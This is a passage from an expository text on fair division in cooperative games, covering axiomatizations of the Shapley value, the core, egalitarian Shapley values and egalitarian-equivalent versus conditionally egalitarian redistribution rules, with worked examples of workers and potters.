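2. In the game where every group is worth 0, all agents are interchangeable and there is nothing to share, so everyone gets 0. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in this one, namely none. By step 1 she gets 0 too.
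3. If the game is a single unanimity game times a dividend, the agents outside the group are null players and get 0. Its members are interchangeable and share the dividend equally.
4. Now suppose the rule pays the Shapley value in every game with k dividends or fewer, and take a game with k + 1. Some agents may be missing from at least one of the k + 1 groups. For each such agent, delete the dividends of all groups she doesn't belong to. Her marginal contributions stay the same, because she never added anything to those dividends, and at most k are left. By step 1 her pay also stays the same, so she gets her Shapley value.
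5. The remaining agents belong to all k + 1 groups. No group produces anything unless all of them are in it, which makes them interchangeable, so they get equal pay. Everyone else already gets the Shapley value and the total is fixed, so equal shares of what is left are their Shapley values too.

We can find worker 3's pay with the same steps. We delete the dividends of worker 1, worker 2 and the pair they form, because she belongs to none of these groups. This leaves a smaller game in which the pair of workers 1 and 3 has a dividend of 6 and the full team has another 6. Worker 3 still adds 6 to worker 1, 12 to workers 1 and 2 together, and nothing to any other group.

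In this smaller game worker 2 takes part only in the team's dividend. To find her pay, we can delete the other dividend, which leaves a single dividend of 6. She gets a third of it, which is 2. The smaller game has 12 to share, so workers 1 and 3 split the remaining 10 and get 5 each. Worker 3 must therefore also get 5 in the original game, and we have shown this without averaging over orders of arrival.

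The argument uses artificial intermediate games, and a rule may not apply to all of them. Suppose we only want a rule for superadditive games, in which two separate groups never lose by merging. If any two of three players can win a prize of 1, each pair has a dividend of 1 and the full group has a dividend of −2. Deleting the dividend of players 2 and 3 leaves a game in which players 1 and 2 produce 1 together, but all three produce 0. That game is not superadditive. An earlier working paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982), avoids this problem by writing each game as a fully symmetric game minus a number of unanimity games, and using induction on the number subtracted.

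Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, instead changes the game step by step until all the agents are interchangeable, keeping one agent's marginal contributions fixed at each step. In his example nobody produces anything alone. Agents 1 and 2 produce 3 together, 1 and 3 produce 1, 2 and 3 produce 2, and all three produce 3. To find agent 2's pay, he raises what agents 1 and 3 produce together to 2 and the total for all three to 4. This doesn't affect what agent 2 adds to any group, and it makes agents 1 and 2 interchangeable. He then lowers what agents 1 and 2 produce together to 2 and the total to 3, which doesn't affect what agent 3 adds to any group and makes all three interchangeable.

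Now every pair produces 2 and everyone gets 1. Agent 3 also gets 1 in the middle game, which leaves 3 for agents 1 and 2, or 1.5 each. So agent 2 gets 1.5 in the original game.

Pintér uses the method to show that the theorem also holds within several narrower classes of games. One is additive games, in which nobody's work affects anybody else's. There the three conditions give each person her own product, and Locke's argument about the fruits of labour is precise. Such results need separate proofs because axioms that single out a rule in one class may not do so in another. Pintér notes that Shapley's own axioms single out his value for games in which a larger group never produces less, but not for games in which a larger group always produces more.

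### Pay that ignores everyone else's contribution

Young's proof uses strong monotonicity only in step 1, to show that an agent's pay depends only on her own marginal contributions. Young himself noticed that this weaker condition, now known as marginality, is enough, and remarked that it "is a type of independence condition rather than a monotonicity condition" (quoted in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, 2023).

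Marginality by itself would allow a rule that pays people less the more they contribute. It forces pay to rise with contribution only when combined with symmetry and budget balance. Someone who believes that pay should depend only on a person's own contributions, that equals should get equal pay and that all the money should be paid out is therefore committed to rewarding contribution, and specifically to paying each person their Shapley value.

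Each condition is necessary:

- Without budget balance, the Banzhaf index would qualify.
- Without symmetry, we could pay people what they add in one fixed order of arrival. For the order 1, 2, 3 this happens to give each worker 12.
- Without marginality, we could divide everything equally.

In the previous section, monotonicity kept Ana's and Ben's shares of a fixed bonus from changing. That doesn't happen here, because marginal contributions are linked. If Ana and Ben are the whole group, her contributions are v(Ana) and v(both) − v(Ben), and his are v(Ben) and v(both) − v(Ana). Hers can't change unless his or the total changes too.

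No pay scheme in which colleagues share good and bad years can satisfy marginality. Suppose worker 1 buys a machine that lets her produce 30 more, alone or in any group. The total rises from 36 to 66, but workers 2 and 3 add the same amounts as before, so they still get 11 and 5, and worker 1 gets 50. That may seem right, since she paid for the machine. Suppose instead that she causes damage of 60 in any group she joins. The team then loses 24, but workers 2 and 3 still get 11 and 5, so worker 1 has to pay in 40.

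### Groups that could do better on their own

A group may also refuse the division. Suppose agent 1 owns a van and agents 2 and 3 can drive. The van with either driver earns 1, a second driver adds nothing, and nobody earns anything without both a van and a driver. The owner adds 1 unless she arrives first, so her Shapley value is 2/3. Each driver adds 1 only if he arrives second, after the owner, which happens in one of the six orders, so each driver gets 1/6. The owner and one driver therefore get 5/6 together, but they could earn 1 without the other driver.

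The owner and the first driver together get 5/6, but they could earn 1 without the second driver. Game theorists call a division of v(N) stable if every group gets at least its own worth, and they call the set of stable divisions the core. The only division in the core here gives 1 to the owner and 0 to each driver. If either driver got anything, the owner and the other driver would be left with less than the 1 they could earn together.

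In the core nobody can get more than what she adds by joining last, because everyone else together must get at least what they could produce without her. Either driver alone is dispensable, so competition between them pushes their pay to zero. The Shapley value gives them something for the joining orders in which they would have been needed. If the drivers can undercut each other, a division that follows the Shapley value won't last on its own, but this matters much less if an employer or a court imposes it.

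The two ideas are compatible in a convex game, where an agent never adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it. If we pay each agent what she adds in some order of arrival, each member of a group S gets at least what she would have added if only S had been arriving, and those amounts add up to v(S). So every order gives a division in the core, and the average of these divisions is also in the core. The three-worker game is convex, and 20, 11 and 5 is a stable division. Paying each worker 12 is also stable, so the threat of leaving doesn't determine how much contribution should count.

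A rule that treats equals equally cannot both satisfy strong monotonicity and always choose from the core when there is one. By Young's theorem the only candidate is the Shapley value, which lies outside the core in the van example. A weaker way to reward contribution is coalitional monotonicity, which requires that no member of a group gets less when the worth of that group rises and nothing else changes. Strong monotonicity implies it, because such a rise increases one marginal contribution of each member and lowers none of their others.

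Young proved in 1985 that no rule that selects from the core is coalitionally monotonic for games with five or more agents. *Core and monotonic allocation methods* (Housman and Clark, 1998) extended this result to four or more agents, and showed that with three agents, infinitely many rules that select from the core are coalitionally monotonic.

Izquierdo and Rafels give a short proof in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, shown here with one choice of numbers. Kim and Lou write songs, Mia and Ned sing, and a song needs one writer and one singer. Kim and Mia earn 3 together, Kim and Ned earn 2, Lou and Ned earn 3, and Lou and Mia earn 2. Any three of them can form only one writer-singer pair at a time, so they earn 3, and all four together earn 6. Paying each person 1.5 is stable, so the core isn't empty.

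Now suppose Kim, Lou and Mia can earn 6 as a trio, with nothing else changed. In the core the trio must get all 6, so Ned gets 0. Lou must get at least 3, because he and Ned could earn 3, and Kim must get at least 2, because she and Ned could earn 2. That leaves at most 1 for Mia. She belongs to the trio whose worth has risen, so under coalitional monotonicity she can't have received more than 1 before.

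The same argument with each of the other three trios shows that Ned, Kim and Lou can't have had more than 1 either. The four would then have got at most 4 in total, but there were 6 to divide. The proof extends to larger groups by adding people who contribute nothing, since they get nothing in the core.

The Shapley value would pay everyone 1.5 at first. After the trio's discovery, it gives Kim, Lou and Mia 1.75 each and Ned 0.75. Nobody in the trio loses from the discovery, but together they get only 5.25 when they could earn 6 by leaving.

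Izquierdo and Rafels also show that letting a rule select several divisions at once doesn't help. They quote the game theorist Michael Maschler, who concluded that one sometimes has to give up the core if monotonicity matters for incentives. That seems right for a firm whose members can't easily leave in groups, but it is less convincing for an alliance of independent companies, where a division that rewards improvement is of little use if it causes the alliance to break up.

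### Letting the total matter

People may also reject strong monotonicity because it ignores how much there is to share. van den Brink, Funaki and Ju (2013), in *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism*, object that it protects an agent's pay even if the group goes from sharing a surplus of 100 to paying a cost of 100. Their weak monotonicity adds a condition:

if v(N) ≥ w(N), and agent i's marginal contribution to every group is at least as high in v as in w, then i gets at least as much in v as in w.

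So a worker whose contributions have not fallen can still lose money when the total falls. Equal division now passes the test, as does any mixture of the form

α × Shapley value + (1 − α) × equal share of v(N), with α between 0 and 1.

When an agent's contributions and the total have both risen or stayed the same, neither part of the mixture can fall. These mixtures go by the name of egalitarian Shapley values, and Reinoud Joosten introduced them in 1996. De Clippel and Rozen's formula for their participants' choices has the same form. With α = 1/2, the three workers get:

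| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 20 | 11 | 5 |
| Equal division | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Half of each | 16 | 11.5 | 8.5 |

Suppose worker 1 now produces 12 less in any group, so the total falls to 24. Under the Shapley value, she bears the whole loss and the payoffs are 8, 11 and 5. Under the half-and-half mixture, the payoffs are 8, 9.5 and 6.5, so workers 2 and 3 each lose 2 even though they contribute as much as before. This violates strong monotonicity but not weak monotonicity.

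Van den Brink and colleagues prove that the mixtures are the only rules that satisfy budget balance, symmetry in Shapley's sense, weak monotonicity and linearity. Linearity means that the rule is additive and that payoffs double when all the worths double. They first show that weak monotonicity and symmetry together imply the ranking condition. If i adds at least as much as j to every group, swapping their names leaves the total unchanged and raises none of i's contributions. By weak monotonicity, i then gets at least as much in the original game as in the swapped one. By symmetry, her payoff in the swapped game equals j's payoff in the original, so in the original she gets at least as much as j.

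The rest of the proof shows that a single number determines the whole rule. Take three agents, one of whom produces 1 in any group while the other two add nothing. The idle agents get equal amounts. They get no more than the producer, by the ranking condition, and no less than 0, by comparison with the game in which everything is worth 0. So each idle agent gets (1 − α)/3 for some α between 0 and 1.

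Now suppose that two agents are both needed to produce the 1. The third agent is idle in both games and the total is the same, so weak monotonicity requires her to get the same (1 − α)/3. The two producers split the rest equally. Linearity extends the result to all other games, so anyone who accepts the four conditions only has to decide how much an idle member of a productive group should get. Under the half-and-half mixture, an idle worker in a team of three gets a sixth of the output.

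That decision matters even in a group of two. Moulin's pianist and violinist would each get a fraction α of their own earnings and half of what remains. Under the half-and-half mixture, Teresa would get $92,500, midway between her Shapley value and an equal share. Van den Brink and colleagues show that the choice for two agents determines the rule for larger groups, if the rule is also consistent in the following sense.

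When one agent leaves with her payoff, the others face a reduced game. Each group of remaining agents can either keep working with her and cover that payoff, or manage without her. Larger groups are more likely to have her cooperation. A rule is consistent if it pays the remaining agents the same in the reduced game as in the original.

For example, suppose worker 3 leaves with her Shapley payoff of 5. Worker 1 has worker 3's cooperation with probability 1/2, so worker 1's worth in the reduced game is half of 18 − 5 plus half of 12, which is 12.5. Worker 2's worth is half of 6 − 5 plus half of 6, which is 3.5. Together they have 31 to share. Giving each their own worth plus half of the remaining 15 gives them their Shapley payoffs again, 20 and 11. The half-and-half mixture passes the same test when worker 3 leaves with 8.5. So people who disagree about α can still agree on how to extend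 a rule from two agents to many.

Van den Brink and colleagues also claimed that none of their four conditions follows from the rest. To show that linearity was needed, they proposed a rule that pays the Shapley value when the total is at most 10 and divides the total equally when it is higher. But this rule is not weakly monotonic. In a group of three, an agent who produces everything alone gets 10 when the total is 10, but only 11/3 when she raises it to 11.

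As Abe and Nakada report, André Casajus and Frank Huettner proved in 2014 that linearity is unnecessary with three or more agents. Budget balance, equal pay for equal contributions and weak monotonicity already imply that the rule is one of the mixtures. With two agents, other rules also meet these three conditions. One such rule splits the total equally, then takes the difference between the agents' separate outputs, capped at 10, and moves half of it from the weaker agent to the stronger.

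Symmetry is harder to give up, because the ranking condition can then fail. Abe and Nakada replace the equal share in the mixture with one that depends on an agent's priority, such as her seniority. Weak monotonicity still holds, because a fixed share of the total can't fall when the total rises. But if worker 3 has all the priority and α is 1/2, she gets 2.5 + 18 = 20.5, while worker 1, who contributes the most, gets 10. Each worker's pay still rises with her own contribution, as it did for the farm owner's niece and her colleague.

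### Where the additivity comes from

None of the conditions in Young's theorem and its successors mentions adding games together, yet the rules that satisfy them are all additive. Young explains that, in his case, marginality implies additivity when combined with symmetry and budget balance. According to *Deriving Egalitarian and Proportional Principles from Individual Monotonicity* (Funaki and Koriyama, 2024), Koji Yokote and Yukihiko Funaki turned this into a general method in 2017. They used linear algebra to show how different monotonicity conditions, alone or in combination, lead to different linear rules and mixtures of them. Satoshi Nakada's *Shapley Meets Debreu* (2024) explains the same connection with tools from decision theory.

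One of Funaki and Koriyama's results shows the mechanism most clearly. The surplus is what a group produces beyond its members' separate outputs. Funaki and Koriyama require that an agent's pay not fall if the surplus stays the same and her separate output doesn't fall. As in Young's proof, it follows that her pay can depend only on the surplus and her separate output.

For the three workers the surplus is 36 − 18 = 18. If nobody produced anything alone and the surplus were still 18, each would get 6. Adding worker 1's separate output of 12 to the total doesn't change the surplus or the separate outputs of workers 2 and 3, so their pay can't change. The budget must balance, so all 12 go to worker 1. Worker 2's separate output of 6 goes to worker 2 for the same reason. Each worker therefore gets 6 plus their own separate output, which gives 18, 12 and 6.

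Each condition of this kind picks out a rule by limiting what an agent's pay may depend on:

| An agent's pay may depend on | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her marginal contributions to all groups | 20 | 11 | 5 |
| Her separate output and the surplus | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Her last-place contribution and the amount by which these contributions exceed the total | 22 | 10 | 4 |
| Her separate output and the ratio of the total to all separate outputs | 24 | 12 | 0 |
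| The total alone | 12 | 12 | 12 |

All five rules treat equals equally, share out exactly 36 and never lower an agent's pay when the quantities in her row move in her favour, yet worker 3's pay ranges from 0 to 12 across them. The principle "more contribution, more pay" is therefore little help in choosing between them. Choosing a rule means deciding which facts about the group may affect a person's pay, and the three workers could reasonably disagree about that.

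In their 2026 paper, Funaki and colleagues study how to repair rules that don't balance the budget. Under fairly mild conditions on the repair, they arrive at two methods, which are to share the missing or excess amount equally or to scale all payoffs in the same proportion. If we repair the Banzhaf index for the three workers by giving each of them a third of the missing 1.5, they get 20, 11 and 5, the same as under the Shapley value. Equal sharing gives the Shapley value in any game with three agents, because the Banzhaf index and the Shapley value then give the same differences in pay. With four agents, the two can disagree even about who should get more, as they did about Ivo and Jan.

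## Egalitarian-equivalent redistribution: paying for effort at a common talent

Unlike the rules in the last table, the egalitarian-equivalent rule distinguishes skill from hard work, by valuing everyone's effort as if they all had the same talent.

In 1974 Pazner and Schmeidler found that when people differ in skill, every efficient way of sharing work and goods may leave somebody envying another person's combination of the two. In *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations* (1978), they proposed another test of fairness. An allocation is egalitarian-equivalent if there is one bundle of goods that everyone finds exactly as good as their own.

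Suppose Ann gets 12 apples and Bo gets 12 loaves. Ann values an apple as much as two loaves, and Bo values a loaf as much as two apples. Each would be just as happy with 8 apples and 8 loaves, so the allocation is egalitarian-equivalent. Nobody receives this common bundle, and there isn't enough food to give it to both of them. By this measure the two are equally well off, and using it doesn't require comparing Ann's happiness with Bo's.

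According to *Compensation and Responsibility* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2006), Marc Fleurbaey adapted the test in 1995 to people with unequal talents. A bundle now consists of some money and a talent. Talents can't be transferred, so money has to make up for differences in talent. The allocation passes if everyone finds her own bundle exactly as good as a common sum of money combined with a common reference talent. In the same year, Walter Bossert described a simple model of redistribution in which people's characteristics determine their incomes, and Fleurbaey and Bossert combined the test with this model in 1996.

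In that model, an agent with effort e and talent t earns f(e, t) before any redistribution. With n agents and a reference talent r, the egalitarian-equivalent rule pays agent k

xₖ = f(eₖ, r) + (1/n) × [the sum of f(eᵢ, tᵢ) over all agents − the sum of f(eᵢ, r) over all agents].

The remainder that the agents share equally is the difference between their actual total earnings and the total they would earn if they all had the reference talent. The model assumes that talents are known and that the redistribution rule does not affect how hard each person works.

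Suppose three potters sell their pots for 1 each. A works 10 hours and makes 3 pots an hour, B works 10 hours and makes 1 pot an hour, and C works 5 hours and makes 3 pots an hour. Income is effort (hours worked) times talent (pots per hour), so they earn 30, 10 and 15. If they all had a talent of 1, they would earn 10, 10 and 5, or 25 in total. They actually earn 55, so each gets their hypothetical earnings plus a third of the remaining 30. If they all had a talent of 3, they would earn 75 in total, which is 20 more than they actually earn, so each must give up 6.67 of their hypothetical earnings.

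| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Pots per hour | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Own product | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| Pay at reference talent 1 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Pay at reference talent 3 | 23.33 | 23.33 | 8.33 |

C makes more pots than B but receives less at either reference talent. The rule therefore rewards effort, and it violates the ranking condition if contribution means product. The Shapley value rewards product instead, leaving the incomes at 30, 10 and 15, because nobody's work here affects anybody else's.

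In Salonia's example, the two schemes that removed the influence of bequests were the egalitarian-equivalent rules with reference bequests of 2 and 3.

### What an extra hour earns

Suppose potter k works slightly longer. Her income at the reference talent rises by the marginal product of effort at that talent. The amount left to share changes by her own marginal product minus the one at the reference talent, and she gets 1/n of this change. Her pay for the extra effort is therefore

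(1 − 1/n) × the marginal product at the reference talent + (1/n) × her own marginal product.

Every other potter's pay changes by

(1/n) × (her own marginal product − the marginal product at the reference talent).

An extra hour has these effects among the three potters:

| | Extra output | Gain to the potter herself | Gain to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C, reference talent 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
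| B, reference talent 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A or C, reference talent 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B, reference talent 3 | 1 | 2.33 | −0.67 |

In the last row B makes one more pot and receives 2.33 for it, so A and C cover the difference. This happens whenever an extra hour would produce more at the reference talent than at the worker's own. In a large group 1/n is small, and B's reward comes close to 3 for every pot.

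In the first two rows, A gains 1.67 from an extra hour and B gains only 1, although the rule is supposed to ignore talent. But A's extra hour also gives B 0.67, and whichever of them works longer ends up exactly 1 ahead of the other. Cappelen and Tungodden's 2004 working paper *Rewarding effort* uses two definitions of reward. The counterfactual reward is how much more a person gets than she would have got with less effort, and the interpersonal reward is how much more she gets than someone who makes less effort. The egalitarian-equivalent rule makes the interpersonal reward independent of talent, but not the counterfactual reward.

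### Two demands that conflict

People who want to compensate for talent and leave effort alone could ask for two things:

- Equal pay for equal effort: two agents who make the same effort end up with the same pay, whatever their talents.
- Equal transfers for equal talent: two agents with the same talent receive the same transfer, or pay the same tax, whatever their efforts.

The argument for equal transfers is that A and C earn different amounts only because they work different hours, so redistribution should not change the gap in income. Fleurbaey and Maniquet call this the principle of natural reward, because it leaves people the extra income they would earn anyway by working more.

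Equal pay for equal effort has wide support, at least in the abstract. *Personal responsibility and income distribution* (Cappelen and Tungodden, 2005) reports a Norwegian survey of 1,062 people in which 88% agreed that the same labour effort should bring the same income. But only 48% wanted to eliminate inequalities due to factors beyond a person's control, and talent is the standard example of such a factor. Some of the 88% may have been thinking of two people in the same job.

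With three potters, the division at reference talent 3 meets both demands, since it takes 6.67 each from A and C, who are equally talented, and pays A and B the same. If a fourth potter, D, joins and works 5 hours at 1 pot an hour, she earns 5.

1. A and C have the same talent, so they must receive the same transfer. The gap between their pay must then equal the gap between their products, which is 30 − 15 = 15.
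2. B and D also have the same talent, so the gap between their pay must be 10 − 5 = 5.
3. A and B work the same hours and so do C and D. Equal pay for equal effort therefore requires the gap between A and C to be the same as the gap between B and D.

The gap would have to be 15 and 5 at once, so no rule can meet both demands in this group.

The argument works for any two levels of effort and any two talents, unless the additional effort produces the same amount at both talents. A rule can therefore satisfy both conditions in every group only if income is additively separable, that is, if it has the form f(e, t) = g(e) + h(t). Suppose every potter earns 2 an hour for her time, plus a fixed fee for her designs of 5 times her talent. The four potters would then earn 35, 25, 25 and 15. If each keeps what she earned for her time and they share the 40 in design fees equally, they get 30, 30, 20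 and 20. The equally talented A and C each pay 5, and B and D each receive 5.

In this case, the reference talent no longer affects final incomes, because raising it by 1 adds 5 to everybody's income at the reference talent and takes 5 from everybody's share of the remainder. We also don't need to know how much of an income is due to effort in absolute terms. Tungodden (2001) points out in *Responsibility and Redistribution* that moving a constant amount from the talent part to the effort part would leave final incomes unchanged.

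In 1997, Yves Sprumont proposed a weaker condition than equal transfers. Under it, no one receives money while an equally talented person pays. If we pay the four potters in proportion to their hours, they get 20, 20, 10 and 10. A pays 10 and C pays 5, while B receives 10 and D receives 5, so this division meets the weaker condition and still gives equal pay for equal effort. But Fleurbaey and Maniquet show that even these two conditions can conflict when people have two skills and divide their effort between them differently.

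### Giving up one demand or the other

The egalitarian-equivalent rule always gives equal pay for equal effort. The conditionally egalitarian rule instead keeps equal transfers for equal talent. It needs a reference effort q and pays agent k

xₖ = f(eₖ, tₖ) − f(q, tₖ) + (1/n) × the sum of f(q, tᵢ) over all agents.

If everyone made the reference effort, everyone would get the average income. An agent's transfer depends on her talent and never on her own effort, so she keeps the whole gain from making more than the reference effort and bears the whole loss from making less.

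| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own product | 30 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Egalitarian-equivalent, reference talent 1 | 17.50 | 17.50 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| Egalitarian-equivalent, reference talent 3 | 22.50 | 22.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Conditionally egalitarian, reference effort 5 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Conditionally egalitarian, reference effort 10 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 15 |

At a reference effort of 5, talented potters pay 5 and the others receive 5. This equalises C and D, who both work five hours, but B still gets 10 less than A for the same ten hours. At a reference effort of 10, the transfer doubles. A and B are now equal, but the rule taxes C as if she worked ten hours, so she gets 10 less than D even though they work the same hours and she is the better potter.

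B has a good complaint at the lower reference effort, because her low talent costs her more the longer she works, and a transfer that ignores her hours can't make up for that. Fleurbaey and Maniquet give the standard reply that people who are responsible for their effort can't complain about the consequences of choosing an unusually high or low level.

Tungodden rejects this reply. He argues that a talented person can be held responsible for working hard, but not for being a talented person who works hard. A makes 15 more pots than C because she works five hours longer. Even a potter with a talent of 1 would have made 5 more in that time. The other 10 depend on A's talent, so letting her keep them rewards something she didn't choose. This argument seems right, and it shows that someone who believes in responsibility needn't accept equal transfers for equal talent. But it doesn't establish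 that A's extra hours should be valued at 5 pots, since a potter with a talent of 2 would have made 10 in the same time.

### Axioms for the two rules

Each rule follows from one strong condition and one weak one. Luttens and Van de gaer (2004) note in *Lorenz dominance and non-welfaristic redistribution* that each rule fully achieves one of the two goals and serves the other only at a reference point.

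For the egalitarian-equivalent rule, the strong condition is solidarity, which requires everyone's pay to change by the same amount if anybody's talent changes. The weak condition is that no money changes hands when everybody has the reference talent. Fleurbaey and Bossert showed that the egalitarian-equivalent rule is the only one that meets both conditions. To see why, suppose all three potters have the reference talent of 1, so they earn and keep 10, 10 and 5. If A's and C's talent then rises to 3, total income rises by 30. Everyone's pay must rise by the same amount, so each potter gets 10 more, and they end up with 20, 20 and 15.

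The strong condition for the conditionally egalitarian rule is that a change in one person's effort affects only her own pay. The weak condition is that everyone gets the same pay when all make the reference effort. If the four potters all work the reference 5 hours, they earn 15, 5, 15 and 5 before redistribution, and each gets 10 after it. If A then works 10 hours, she makes 15 more pots and keeps the whole gain, so she gets 25. If B works 10 hours, B makes 5 more pots and gets 15.

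Fleurbaey's 1995 characterisation replaces solidarity with consistency, which here requires that when some agents leave with their payments, the others' payments stay the same. He proved it for a related model in which a group shares a fixed sum of money. The argument carries over to incomes if the total to share can be any amount. We give each potter an imaginary twin who works the same hours but has the reference talent. By consistency, we can treat any potter and her twin as a group of two, and they must get the same pay because they make the same effort. We can also treat all the twins as a group, and they must receive the same transfer because they all have the reference talent. Each potter therefore gets what her effort would earn at the reference talent plus an amount that is the same for everyone. By consistency, this still holds when we remove the twins.

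A fixed reference talent can, oddly, redistribute income even when there are no differences in talent to compensate for. Suppose all three potters make 1 pot an hour and work the same hours as before, so they earn 10, 10 and 5. With the reference fixed at 3, the rule pays them 13.33, 13.33 and −1.67. It takes 6.67 from C and gives it to the other two, who differ from her only in working longer.

We can avoid this by letting the reference depend on the talents in the group, for example by always using the lowest one. When everybody has the same talent, that talent is the reference and nobody pays or receives anything. Another way, which Moulin proposed in 1994, is to apply the rule once with each agent's talent as the reference and average the results. This gives A and B 22.22 each and C 10.56.

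But any such repair violates solidarity. If everybody has a talent of 1 and there are no transfers, the potters get 10, 10 and 5. If everybody has a talent of 3, they get 30, 30 and 15. So when talent rises from 1 to 3, A and B each gain 20 and C gains only 10. Unless income is additively separable, we can't have both equal shares in every change of talent and no transfers among equally talented people. The second seems harder to give up, because a scheme meant to compensate for differences in talent has no reason to transfer money when talents are equal.

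### Choosing the reference talent

The reference talent determines how much more people get for working more. A potter who works one hour more than another is paid exactly r more. Tungodden notes that Fleurbaey and Bossert thought the choice of reference talent important but left it open. He argues for setting it at the lowest marginal productivity in the group.

In one of Tungodden's examples, going from low to high effort raises a talented person's income by 80 and an untalented person's by 70. Everyone in this society would gain at least 70 from the extra effort, so that part of the talented person's gain can't depend on her talent. For Tungodden, whether she should keep the other 10 is a question about compensation, which responsibility doesn't settle. He proposes that under any account of responsibility, when somebody works harder, her pay should rise by at least what the least productive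 person would have gained from the same extra effort, and by no more than she adds herself.

By the formula for an extra hour, B gets 2.33 for making one pot at reference talent 3, which is above the upper limit. At reference talent 0.5 she gets only 0.67, which is below the lower limit. At reference talent 1 she gets 1, and A and C get 1.67, which is between 1 and 3. Tungodden proves that only one rule satisfies these limits and equal pay for equal effort. It gives the same pay as the egalitarian-equivalent rule with the least productive person's talent as the reference. His proof requires that the ranking of people by productivity is the same at every level of effort. If one potter is faster in the first five hours and another in the next five, no rule meets the conditions.

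We can reach the same reference talent by requiring that nobody's extra effort make others worse off. When a worker exerts more effort, each of the others gains 1/n times the amount by which the worker's marginal product exceeds the marginal product at the reference talent. The reference talent must therefore have the lowest marginal product, so that this gain is never negative. Fleurbaey and Maniquet report that Cappelen and Tungodden also studied the reverse condition, under which nobody may benefit from another person's extra effort, and which leads to the highest talent as the reference.

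The weakness of Tungodden's proposal is that the pay for effort depends on who else is in the group. If a fourth person joins who can't make any pots at all, the lowest talent is 0 and an extra hour of work no longer earns anyone more. The 55 would then be split equally, 13.75 each. A, B and C still work as long and as well as before, and it is hard to see why their effort should now be worth nothing.

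The average talent has a different justification. In the group of four, the potters who work ten hours produce a total of 40, and those who work five hours produce a total of 20.

| Reference talent | Total pay of A and B | Total pay of C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 25 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 45 | 15 |

At a reference talent of 2, the average, money moves between talented and untalented potters but not between those who work long hours and those who work short ones. Cappelen and Tungodden make this point in their 2005 paper. In this example, the result depends on the long-hours and short-hours groups having the same mix of talents. Cappelen and Tungodden also think the final choice has to be political.

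Voters who care about inequality would have a preference about the reference talent. Luttens and Van de gaer compare the distributions by Lorenz dominance, which ranks one distribution above another if the poorest people get a larger share of the total, wherever we draw the line between them and the rest. A lower reference talent gives a more equal distribution when effort produces more for talented people, as it does for the potters, and a higher one does when effort produces less for them.

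They find no such ranking for the conditionally egalitarian rule. Lowering the reference effort from 10 to 5 raises the pay of the poorest potter, C, from 5 to 10, but it also raises the highest pay from 20 to 25. The poorest and the richest potter are both talented, and talented potters pay less tax when the reference effort is lower.

The reference talent matters less if we don't divide the remainder equally. In 1997, Iñigo Iturbe-Ormaetxe suggested instead scaling everybody's income at the reference talent by the same proportion until the incomes add up to the actual total. When income is effort times talent, the reference cancels out, so A and B get 22 each and C gets 11, in proportion to their hours. Equal division has the same effect when effort and talent are added instead of multiplied.

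### How other people's effort affects pay

In *Reward and Responsibility*, Cappelen and Tungodden (2003) approach these rules by asking how one person's extra effort should affect other people's income. It has no effect under the conditionally egalitarian rule and affects everyone else equally under the egalitarian-equivalent rule. They also devised a serial rule, under which it affects only those who work longer than that person did before the increase.

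The serial rule starts with the hours that all three potters work. In five hours each, they make 15, 5 and 15 pots, so each gets a third of 35, which is 11.67. A and B make another 20 in their next five hours and split them, which brings each to 21.67. If A worked even longer, C's pay wouldn't change. According to Fleurbaey and Maniquet, two properties characterise the rule when effort and talent complement each other: equal pay for equal effort, and no change in a person's pay when someone who already works at least as long works more. The rule needs no reference talent, because the people who work an hour share what that hour produces.

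Cappelen and Tungodden (2009), in *Rewarding effort*, the published version of their working paper, favour a generalised egalitarian-equivalent rule. It replaces income at the reference talent with a schedule w(e) that puts a price on each level of effort:

xₖ = w(eₖ) + (1/n) × [the sum of all incomes − the sum of w(eᵢ) over all agents].

Suppose we require equal pay for equal effort, and also require that when one person changes her effort, everyone else's transfer changes by the same amount. Fleurbaey and Maniquet explain that these two conditions don't determine the pay schedule. An employer could meet both and still pay double for every hour after the fifth, even if nobody becomes more productive then. Using a reference talent is one way to choose the schedule, and it at least ties the price of effort to what effort can produce.

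Under any rule that gives equal pay for equal effort, a person may work more than before and be paid less. For example, at reference talent 1, if A works an eleventh hour while C stops working, A's pay falls from 20 to 18.33. Cappelen and Tungodden (2007), in *Redistribution and Marginal Productivity Reward*, prove that we can rule out such cases only by making every transfer a lump sum, which doesn't depend on anyone's effort.

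To see why, suppose that A works the same hours in two situations but gets 1 more in the second. Now let everyone in the first situation work slightly longer, so that total output rises by less than 1. Nobody's pay may fall, so A's pay rises by less than 1. She then works longer than in the second situation but gets less, which we wanted to rule out. Her pay can therefore depend only on her own hours, and the same is true for everyone else. If A alone works another hour, the others' pay stays the same, so she gets everything she adds.

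The conditionally egalitarian rule passes this test, because its transfers depend only on talent. But A owes her tax even if she doesn't work. Cappelen and Tungodden regard that as forced labour, since she would have to work to pay it. If we also forbid negative pay, the only scheme left is one in which everyone keeps exactly what she earns.

They consider it very attractive that more effort never brings less pay, whatever others do. The potters example gives a reason to doubt that this is desirable. A's eleventh hour raised her pay by 1.67, and C's decision to stop lowered it by 3.33. So the rule rewarded A's effort but also made her share a loss that C caused. The milder condition, which holds other people's effort fixed, is enough to ensure that working more pays, and the egalitarian-equivalent rule satisfies it.

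Forced labour is a problem for the egalitarian-equivalent rule too. If C stops working, the rule still charges her 6.67 at reference talent 3, whereas at reference talent 1 it would pay her 6.67. If the reference is the lowest talent in the group, nobody ever owes money, because income at that talent is never negative and there is always something left to share. But if someone in the group can't produce anything, using the lowest talent gives everyone equal pay.

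Cappelen and Tungodden (2006), in *A liberal egalitarian paradox*, argue that the problem is not specific to this rule. They combine four conditions:

- Equal effort brings equal pay.
- Nobody who doesn't work owes money.
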